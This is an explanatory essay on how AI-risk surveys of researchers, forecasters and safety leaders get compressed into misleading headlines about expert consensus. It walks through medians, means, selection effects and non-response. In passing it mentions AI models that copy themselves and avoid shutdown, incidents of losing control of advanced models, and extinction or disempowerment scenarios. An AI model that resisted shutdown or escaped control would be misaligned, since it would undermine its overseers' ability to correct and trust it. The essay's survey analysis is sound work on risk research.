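# How expert disagreement on AI risk is turned into apparent consensus

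## What "experts think" can mean

Researchers have surveyed specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) about the technology's future for more than a decade, and since 2016 several of these surveys have asked whether it could lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. Some specialists see almost no danger, while others think disaster is at least as likely as not. Most people never see this range of answers, only a single percentage or a sentence that begins "experts warn" or "experts are not worried".

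Short summaries of what AI researchers think can differ a great deal. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), an article for TIME magazine, the physicist Max Tegmark wrote that half of the researchers in the field put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a study from University College London, reports that only 3% of AI researchers worry most about existential risk, meaning extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe. Both figures come from real surveys, but interpreting them requires some vocabulary, most of which is older than the debate about AI.

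### Asking experts for a probability

There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction from which to calculate the risk. When data are lacking, decision-makers sometimes use expert elicitation, which means asking people with relevant knowledge for structured judgements, often probabilities. In the talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many such exercises on climate and energy, demonstrates the method by asking a colleague about his drive to the airport. He first asks for the longest the drive could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague says it once took an hour and he missed his flight, and he raises his maximum to 65 minutes. Morgan then asks for the shortest time, the probability of various times in between, and finally a best estimate. The order matters because people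 who start from one figure tend not to move far enough away from it, which psychologists call anchoring.

The result is a statement of belief. Morgan treats a probability as a measure of how strongly one person expects something, given all the evidence that person has. It must obey the rules of arithmetic, but two well-informed people can give different figures from the same evidence without either making a mistake. Numbers are still better than words for stating such beliefs. When members of a science advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency put figures on the word "likely", the lowest probability they would accept for it varied by a factor of ten thousand.

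An elicitation also differs from an opinion poll. A pollster wants a sample whose proportions match the population's. Morgan wants the range of responsible judgement in a field, and picks experts to represent every major school of thought. The large AI surveys fall somewhere between the two. They ask for probabilities, as an elicitation does, but they have thousands of respondents, and no interviewer challenges the answers by asking, for example, whether something has ever taken longer than the respondent estimates.

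Morgan says expert elicitation requires people with *predictive* expertise on the topic, which even those who know a lot about it may lack. He most doubts that such expertise exists where the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. His companion paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), adds that elicitation should build on the best available research and not be a cheap substitute for it. Morgan's condition matters for AI risk because it is an open question whether anyone has predictive expertise about human extinction, and a survey of opinion cannot settle it.

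### A panel of ten

Suppose ten experts each estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and their answers are 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%.

That list is the distribution, which shows how many people gave each answer. Everything else is a summary of it. The median is the middle answer when all are in order. With ten answers, the middle falls between the fifth and the sixth, and since both are 5%, the median is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, which here is 162 divided by 10, or 16.2%. The list can also be summarised by choosing a threshold and counting the answers above or below it. Here, four of the ten people say 10% or more, and the other six say 5% or less.

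Each of these supports an accurate headline.

| Headline | Basis | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|
| Experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% | Median | A small and settled number |
| Experts see a 16% risk of extinction on average | Mean | About one chance in six, the odds of Russian roulette |
| Four in ten experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction | The answers 10, 20, 50 and 70 | A large, worried minority |
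| Most experts put the extinction risk at 5% or less | The answers 0, 0, 1, 1, 5 and 5 | A calm majority |

A writer who wanted to alarm readers could also say that most experts put the risk at 5% or *more*. Both statements are true because the two people who said exactly 5% count towards both majorities.

The mean (16.2%) is much higher than the median (5%) because the two highest answers supply 120 of the 162 percentage points that the answers add up to. If the person who said 70% had said 20%, the mean would drop to 11.2% and the median would not change. The median depends on the middle answers, so if the two people who said 5% had said 1%, it would fall to 1%, while the mean would barely change. The median also doesn't show how far apart the answers are, since it would be the same if all ten experts had said 5%.

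These figures are realistic. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the first version of a paper by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues, reports 1,321 researchers' answers to a question about the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Journalists do confuse the two measures. IFLScience, covering this survey, called the 5% the "mean prediction", though it was less than a third of the actual mean.

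A median can also stay the same while the distribution of answers changes. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) compares surveys from 2016 and 2022 in which machine learning researchers gave the probability that the long-run effect of highly advanced AI would be "extremely bad". The median was 5% both times, but the share of respondents who put that probability at 50% or higher rose from 3% to 9%.

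Another headline, "5% of experts expect extinction", is false because it turns a probability into a share of people. If "expect" means "think more likely than not", one of the ten panellists expects extinction (the one who said 70%), which is 10% of the panel. AI Impacts warns readers against misreading its own median this way, and points out that the misreading makes the result look much less alarming than it is. It is also a mistake to turn a share of people into a probability, by reading "four in ten experts see at least a 10% chance" as a 40% chance.

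People make this kind of slip with far more familiar forecasts. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that phrase means. Meteorologists mean that rain follows on three out of ten days like today. A majority chose that reading only in New York; in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most popular answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. When respondents explained the phrase in their own words, several in New York and Berlin said that three out of ten meteorologists believe it will rain. Only a few people made this mistake, but they made it with a kind of forecast they could have heard every day, and nobody has that much practice interpreting probabilities of human extinction.

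Even a correct head count has limits as evidence. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, caution that the fraction of experts who give an estimate may not be proportional to the probability that it is right. If six of ten experts answer "5% or less", that does not make the answer 60% likely to be correct. The six may have read the same papers or trained under the same people.

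### Agreement about what?

A claim that experts agree or are divided is incomplete unless it includes what they agree or disagree about. Experts can agree on a numerical estimate, on whether a risk deserves attention, or on what to do about it, and agreement on one of these does not imply agreement on the others.

AI researchers plainly disagree on the number. The middle half of the 1,321 answers in the Grace survey spanned 19 percentage points. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, the same question, and the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Only three of the ten invented panellists would fall inside that band. The models' estimates are closer together than the researchers', but that doesn't make them more accurate. Morgan's talk includes a chart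 of published values for the speed of light. For more than two decades, physicists agreed on a recommended figure whose margins of error excluded what is now the best measurement.

Agreement that a risk deserves attention is much easier to find. In the journal version of their paper, published in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had. Nobody has to settle on a probability to hold that view: someone at 1% and someone at 50% can both think the subject neglected. The same goes for the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that called for treating extinction risk from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of the best-known people in the field signed it, and the sentence contains no number. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites it and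 then goes on to describe the "dramatically different views" that prominent researchers hold on how large the risk is. (P(doom) is the informal name for a person's own probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster.)

Experts can consider a problem important without giving it priority. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents about computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI system will deliver exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

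People divide along different lines again on policy. When asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% of respondents chose slower than at present, 27% the current speed and 39% faster. The question was about hopes more than laws, but it is hard to see a mandate for either a slowdown or acceleration in the answers. Because 70% wanted more safety research, the answers also suggest that a fair number of researchers want both more safety work and faster progress. People can also agree on policy without sharing a view of catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues found that only one in four of their respondents would let companies train AI models on any publicly available text or images, while more than 65% wanted explicit permission or a way to opt out.

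Writers on both sides of the argument treat agreement about risks as support for a policy. Tegmark treats the 10% chance as grounds for a mission to steer AI away from uncontrolled superintelligence. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from what researchers worry about most that policymakers should work on harms already of public concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Either policy may be right, but neither follows from the survey answers without further premises about costs, benefits and what regulation can achieve.

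### Compression and perceived consensus

Compression means replacing a distribution of views with one figure or statement that hides the spread. It can make experts seem either more or less concerned than they are. Zeff, in *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, a short item for the technology site Gizmodo, presents the median as though the researchers had agreed on it. Karanam, a member of the University College London team, wrote *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answers that question in the headline with "Our survey suggests not", although the survey answers filled 51 categories.

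Some compression is unavoidable, since nobody can keep track of 1,321 separate answers. Knol and colleagues accept that a summary is sometimes necessary, and describe one project that needed single values for a model of how bacteria spread in chicken processing. They also describe a team that questioned experts on the risks of genetically modified crops. That team first published mostly averages, minimums and maximums, but later published the separate judgements because it had come to regard the disagreement as one of its most important findings. Morgan prefers to show the range and leave the experts' answers uncombined. He argues that when experts hold different theories of how something works, the combined result may not represent what any of them thinks. The invented panel has the same problem on a small scale, since its mean is 16.2% and nobody on it gave an answer between 10% and 20%.

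Compression can change perceived consensus, which is how much an audience believes experts agree, whether or not they do. Someone who reads only "experts put the risk at 5%" has no reason to suspect that one of the ten experts said 70% and two said zero.

Expert disagreement can get lost at many points between a survey and a decision. Organisers choose which experts to ask, and a narrow choice leaves less disagreement to report. Only some of the people they invite answer, and the wording of the question steers them towards one aspect of the risk or another. Analysts then summarise the answers with a median, a mean or a threshold, and press officers and journalists reduce the result to a headline. Often there is no survey, and an open letter, a famous name or a viral post is taken to represent the field. The public forms its idea of what experts believe from all this, as do researchers who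 have never seen their colleagues' answers. Officials may then write rules based on a consensus that nobody measured.

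## Which experts were asked, and why groups differ

No register of AI experts exists, so survey organisers have to decide who counts. Some invite researchers who have published machine-learning papers. Others invite specialists in AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm), staff of AI companies, or officials who deal with AI in national security. Some add superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, who may know little about AI. The median estimate of extreme risk is below 1% in one of these groups and 25% in another, though part of that difference comes from differences in the questions they were asked.

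### One tournament, two medians

The cleanest comparison between groups comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, because its AI specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions from June to October 2022. Researchers affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 follow-up study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction due to AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Participants worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

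Anyone who wants a single number from the tournament therefore has to pick a group. At least one 2026 paper cites roughly 3%, the specialists' median, and leaves out the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. A writer who wanted to play down the risk could cite the lower figure just as accurately. Neither median shows how widely individual estimates varied. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates from experts and superforecasters together ran from less than one in a million to 37%.

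Although the gap was much wider for AI, the tournament's experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. So some of the disagreement may have little to do with AI. People who choose to study a danger may already have found it alarming, or they may have learned things about it that a generalist misses.

### People who work on AI safety

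Safety specialists tend to give higher figures still. In May 2021 an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Most of them were at a handful of organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and a 30% chance that it would be so because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. The means were about 30% and 40%.

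These are not probabilities of extinction. As one respondent pointed out, the future could be far better than the present and still fall drastically short of what was possible. The respondents also disagreed widely about the odds. One answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%.

The organiser, who worked in the field, had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would give a probability above 10% to a claim close to the one in the first question. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 (58%) did. The sample is small, but five more of the 19 would have had to answer above 10% for the prediction to hold, so the organiser had overestimated how much people in the field agreed.

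A more recent survey covers people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field. In February 2026, 59 of them gave a probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. The question didn't mention AI, and one respondent's estimate of extinction rested mostly on indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Reporting the median as a 25% chance that AI kills everyone would therefore misstate both the cause and the outcome that the question covered.

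Critics objected that the invitees already shared a view. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, given them memos by central proponents of those ideas, polled them, and then presented the results as agreement among leaders of the field. This critic guessed that the invitees represented roughly 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that the event selected for people concerned about existential risk, but replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos and that the answers varied widely.

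The median is high because people who think the risk is negligible don't become leaders in the effort to prevent it, and the published results include a warning about this. This selection effect is a bigger problem for the survey's findings on priorities. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, a subject that several widely read memos had promoted. On the risk itself, respondents with similar outlooks still gave answers 90 percentage points apart.

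### Company staff, academics and officials

Surveys of AI researchers often mix company staff with academics. The most detailed recent source for comparing the two groups is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for which Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about the prospect of AI systems taking over AI research. Such interviews can show how people reason, but 25 are too few to show how common a view is.

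The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) presents a survey of another group, national security practitioners, on the grounds that what decision-makers believe AI can do matters as much as what it can do. The institute's announcement of the results, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, reports that 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached their threshold for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. Respondents each set their own threshold, so the 61% could include someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 40%.

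Policy experts can also split into camps on questions that have little to do with catastrophe. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, 46% expected the most advanced AI to remain in a few hands in 2035 and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Few gave an answer in between.

| Sample | Source of the sample | Organiser or funder | Date of answers | Question | Result |
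|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 machine-learning authors | Papers at leading AI venues | AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | Probability that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| More than 4,000 AI researchers (O’Donovan and colleagues) | Companies, universities and governments in over 90 countries | University College London | Summer 2024 | Greatest worry about AI | 3% named existential risk |
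| AI specialists in the tournament | AI researchers and other specialists | Forecasting Research Institute | June–October 2022 | Probability of extinction due to AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | People with strong forecasting records | Forecasting Research Institute | June–October 2022 | Probability of extinction due to AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 44 people working on long-term AI risk | Mostly a handful of AI and safety organisations | An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | May 2021 | Probability that the future loses most of its potential value because AI systems do not do what their deployers intended | Median 30%, mean about 40% |
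| 59 AI safety leaders | Guests at a summit on existential risk | The summit's organisers | February 2026 | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 111 AI experts (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*) | Mostly conference authors, plus students, contacts and safety fellows | ERA, a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety | Published January 2025 | Whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% agreed |
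| 25 researchers at companies, universities and nonprofits (Field and colleagues) | Published papers, workshops and referrals | Researchers at MATS, a training programme in AI safety | August–September 2025 | Interviews about AI that automates AI research | 20 named it among the most severe and urgent AI risks |
| 111 national security practitioners and policymakers | National security and policy | Institute for Security and Technology | Published September 2026 | Whether the probability of catastrophe reaches the respondent's own threshold | 61% said it did |

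Only the two tournament rows can be compared directly. The safety leaders' 25% is five times the machine-learning authors' 5%, but the machine-learning authors answered more than two years earlier, and their question was about AI alone and had no deadline. Nobody has asked both groups the same question at the same time, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from differences between the groups themselves.

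Survey dates matter because AI changes quickly and publication is slow. O'Donovan and colleagues' paper is dated March 2026, but its respondents answered in summer 2024. When Tech Brew (2025) covered the results, it pointed out that this was before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. It also reported that 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks. The security survey closed before a series of cybersecurity incidents involving loss of control of advanced models, and its lead author was sure the incidents would have influenced the results.

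### Sceptics and worriers in one project

After the tournament, some readers suspected that its participants had not engaged with one another's arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander wondered whether the "AI experts" were people who build robot arms and had barely encountered the arguments for extinction risk. One participant, by contrast, admitted that after a long time on a forum where most people take AI seriously, he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent progress was hype, and he wasn't ready to argue with them.

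Rosenberg and colleagues designed their follow-up to test these suspicions. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to put the chance above 10%. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

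Over eight weeks the participants debated on a private forum and met opponents one to one by video, summarising each other's positions. The sceptics read essays making the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

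| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The estimates moved closer together, but the arguments were not the main reason. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and policymakers had begun to pay attention. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

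The study's abstract mentions that all the concerned participants were domain experts, so a hurried reader could misreport the 20% as what domain experts in general believe. But the organisers picked those experts because they were worried, and put two domain experts who weren't worried in the sceptical group. The study shows how far apart the two selected groups are and how little eight weeks of argument moved them, but it cannot show how many experts belong to either camp.

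Most of the project went into a search for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates for 2100. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. To explain the scoring, Rosenberg and colleagues imagine a sceptic who starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance that some event happens by 2030. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 1%, as consistent beliefs require. On the study's scale, such a question is between 5% and 10% as informative as learning whether AI causes the catastrophe. At least half of each group had a question at least this informative.

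One of the best questions for bringing the camps together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Finding one would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, while finding none would reassure the concerned. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

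That effect is small partly because of the method. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that people who disagree strongly are unlikely to have one question that would settle their disagreement. If such a question existed, they would already disagree less, because each person's current estimate reflects how they expect the question to turn out. The cruxes also differed between the camps. The concerned cared most about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and evidence of AI systems seeking power.

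The two groups agreed on a good deal. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. When asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

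Over a longer period, the two groups' estimates were close. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human lives very bad within a thousand years. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a summary by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, leads with this finding, saying that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. A writer can therefore use the same 22 people to show near agreement or a disagreement by a factor of more than 160, depending on which question the writer chooses.

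The groups' forecasts reflected different habits of thought. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary asked whether the concerned group trusted such arguments on other subjects or only on AI, which might be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, because the historical record supports the opposite view. The project compared opinions only about AI, so its findings can't settle that exchange. A reworked version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

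### Do the worried know more?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* suggests that many sceptics in AI haven't encountered the arguments. Its 111 respondents rated their agreement with statements about risk and their familiarity with four ideas from the safety literature, including instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with very different aims to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on). People who knew the ideas better were less likely to dismiss the danger. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

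Familiarity with instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring that figure shows that about 5% of the variation in one answer is associated with variation in the other. The correlation with believing that AI researchers *should* be concerned about catastrophe was only 0.09. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes lack of familiarity as "strongly correlated" with lower assessments of risk.

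Its abstract also understates how many respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, putting the figure at only 21%. In the detailed results, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. So at least 37% knew a little about it, and even more had heard of it. Anyone who quotes the abstract will make AI researchers look less informed than the survey found.

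Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that knowledge causes concern, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample makes these two explanations hard to separate. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the study. They knew the terms, and they disagreed far more strongly than other respondents that people overstate the risks. The paper also concedes that experts interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

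One part of the study does provide evidence about cause. Respondents read a randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article that avoided the subject of existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to show a real effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, so this doesn't rule out an effect of deeper study. The adversarial collaboration came much closer to testing deeper study. After a median of 80 hours, its sceptics could summarise the opposing case well, yet their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points, so unfamiliarity with that case can't be what kept their estimates low. But most of them were forecasters with settled opinions, and a machine-learning researcher who has never thought about the question might be easier to persuade.

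Researchers who already worry about AI risk are more likely to read the safety literature, which probably explains much of the link between familiarity and concern, though no study has followed researchers over time to see which came first. Either way, familiarity with that literature is a poor test of whose opinion should count, because it would fill the panel with people who found the subject worth studying, much as a survey of theologians would under-represent atheists.

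### Inside and outside the companies

Field and colleagues asked researchers about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones again. Most of those at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Familiarity with safety terms doesn't explain this divide. Nearly everyone accepted that this kind of self-improvement was possible, and only two people clearly dismissed it.

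The interviewees explained the divide in several ways. Company researchers said they had watched progress up close and seen earlier objections fail. They also said they discussed the subject regularly, with their leaders' encouragement. Academics said their profession rewards criticism and that people in it remember decades of broken promises about AI. One said that a researcher who raised the idea risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Each side also doubted the other's motives. The more sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies need to impress investors, and a company researcher thought academics might fear for their funding. People who believe strongly in rapid progress may also leave universities for the companies, which would create a divide even if neither workplace changed anyone's mind.

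These explanations come from the participants, and the study could not test them. Its 25 participants included seven current company researchers, four former ones and nine academics. The interviewers had invited 182 people, and ten of those who took part came through professional contacts or recommendations from other participants. The interviewers deliberately looked for contrary opinions, which is sensible for mapping arguments but makes the head counts unreliable as estimates for the profession. They say they make no definitive claim about consensus.

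"Industry" is also too broad a category for a headline. In the familiarity study, the 18 industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to say that people overstate catastrophic risks, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale against 3.27. This is compatible with the interviews, because an engineer who applies machine learning at an ordinary firm does different work from a scientist who trains the largest models, and people can expect rapid progress without expecting disaster. But a reporter could use the interviews to write that industry is more worried than academia, and the familiarity study to write the opposite.

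### Does building AI help anyone to forecast it?

A common objection to surveys of people who build AI is that knowing a subject well does not make someone able to predict it, a point Morgan makes about elicitation in general. Karanam accepts this about the University College London survey, writing that the value of researchers' views lay in what they reveal about how the people steering the technology perceive its risks, "not in their predictive power."

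Superforecasters seem to be the obvious alternative because they have a record of being right, but that record covers short-range questions. In one large forecasting competition that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question was open for 214 days, whereas the tournament's extinction questions run for more than 70 years. Research on 25-year forecasts has found that experts can still beat simple extrapolation on some kinds of question, but that they are much less accurate than over two years or less. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that if a long argument fails to persuade smart people chosen for their predictions, this is strong evidence against the argument. The same reader thought the superforecasters had less at stake, because safety researchers who turn out to be right would be among the most important people in history. This is a fair point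 about incentives, but it doesn't show that the superforecasters are right.

One of the tournament's shorter-range questions has already been resolved. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. Field and colleagues note that an OpenAI model did so in 2025. Both forecasts were too late, but the specialists' was closer. This is some evidence that technical knowledge helps in predicting what AI will be able to do, though a single question can't establish it, and anyone who generally expects fast progress will make better forecasts when progress is fast.

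In the tournament, specialists and superforecasters often agreed about near-term developments but still disagreed about the long-term danger, which also depends on what goals AI systems develop and how well societies respond. Knowledge of machine learning helps with some of these questions and hardly at all with the rest, so it is a weaker guide to extinction risk than to near-term developments. The people also don't divide neatly into builders and forecasters, since several of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration had strong public forecasting records on short-range questions.

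The objection is therefore a reason to give less weight to any group's estimate, reassuring and frightening ones alike. A famous engineer who puts the risk at zero has no better record of predicting human extinction than one who puts it at 50%. Most of the questions in the adversarial collaboration resolve by 2030, which will show whether the sceptics or the concerned group better predicted the years until then. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far the more accurate group should then be trusted about 2100.

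## Who answered, and the claim about "half of AI researchers"

Most people invited to take expert surveys on AI don't answer. A low response rate, the share of invited people who answer, does little harm if those people think like the ones who don't. If the two groups hold different views, the results suffer from non-response bias. This problem became the subject of a public argument in 2023, after a result from an AI Impacts survey turned into the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction.

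### Three questions about catastrophe

The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) ran from June to August 2022. The organisers listed everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and randomly assigned each person to either their own survey or another team's. They contacted about 4,271 people and received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%.

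All participants received a general question about the long run. They were asked to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 559 people who answered gave the worst outcome a median of 5%. Just under half of them (48%) gave it 10% or more, and a quarter gave it zero.

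"Extremely bad" can cover many outcomes besides extinction. Grace (2022) writes in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the wording seemed ambiguous in retrospect, so she added two more explicit questions for some participants. One asked how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median of 149 answers was 5%. The other asked how likely human *inability to control* advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median of 162 answers was 10%.

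Those two medians are the wrong way round, because extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Different people answered the two questions, so no single respondent necessarily made this mistake. AI Impacts suggests that the gap could be due to chance or to the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a specific story more probable than a general one that includes it. Grace adds that the middle of the answers was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, so a slightly different group of respondents could have moved the median to either figure.

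### From respondents to researchers

The question about control became the famous one. In early 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk about AI to heads of institutions and media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The first "major takeaway" on the Center's page for the talk, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), is that half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction through a failure to control AI at 10% or more. In a transcript from The Singju Post, Harris states the figure twice and asks the audience to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance that "everybody goes down".

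Harris changed the survey's result by attributing the respondents' answers to AI researchers in general and by omitting disempowerment, leaving only extinction.

Other versions of the claim were less faithful to the questionnaire. Tegmark, whose TIME article appeared a month after the talk, made the claim twice and compared it to half of all astronomers giving an incoming asteroid a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He wrote of AI causing extinction and didn't mention control, but the question closest to that wording had a median of 5%. The website BroBible left out the probability in its headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*. Taken literally, "half" is too low, because anyone who gives extinction a probability above zero believes that AI could cause it, and three-quarters of the people who answered the general question gave the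 "extremely bad" outcome a probability above zero.

Some accounts also cite the survey's total number of respondents when reporting the answers to a single question. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the New York Times of "over 700 top academics", which is roughly everyone who answered any part of the survey. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, correctly says that 48% "of respondents" gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but it describes a survey of 738 conference attendees. The people surveyed were authors, and 559 of them answered that question.

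The presenter Lester Holt gave one of the more careful versions in the NBC interview *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences* (2023). He said that nearly half of the researchers in a recent survey saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". His wording matches the general question and makes clear that the figure comes from a survey. Raskin then repeated the comparison with the plane, again presenting half of the people surveyed as half of the engineers.

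### The 4% figure

In May 2023, Sundin attacked the claim in the Warp News article *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. He pointed out that only 162 of the 4,271 people invited had answered the question Harris was using, which he called a response rate of 4%. By his count, 81 people had answered 10% or more.

Sundin also objected that campaigners had picked the question with the higher median, and that authors from two conferences were not a representative sample of AI researchers. To show the effect of selective reading, he wrote his own headline from the general question: "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" On that question, 110 people put the probability of an extremely good outcome at 50% or more, while 50 people did so for an extremely bad one. He also criticized the plane comparison, saying that asking AI researchers about superintelligence was like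 asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets. AI has advanced since he wrote this in 2023, so his analogy is somewhat weaker now.

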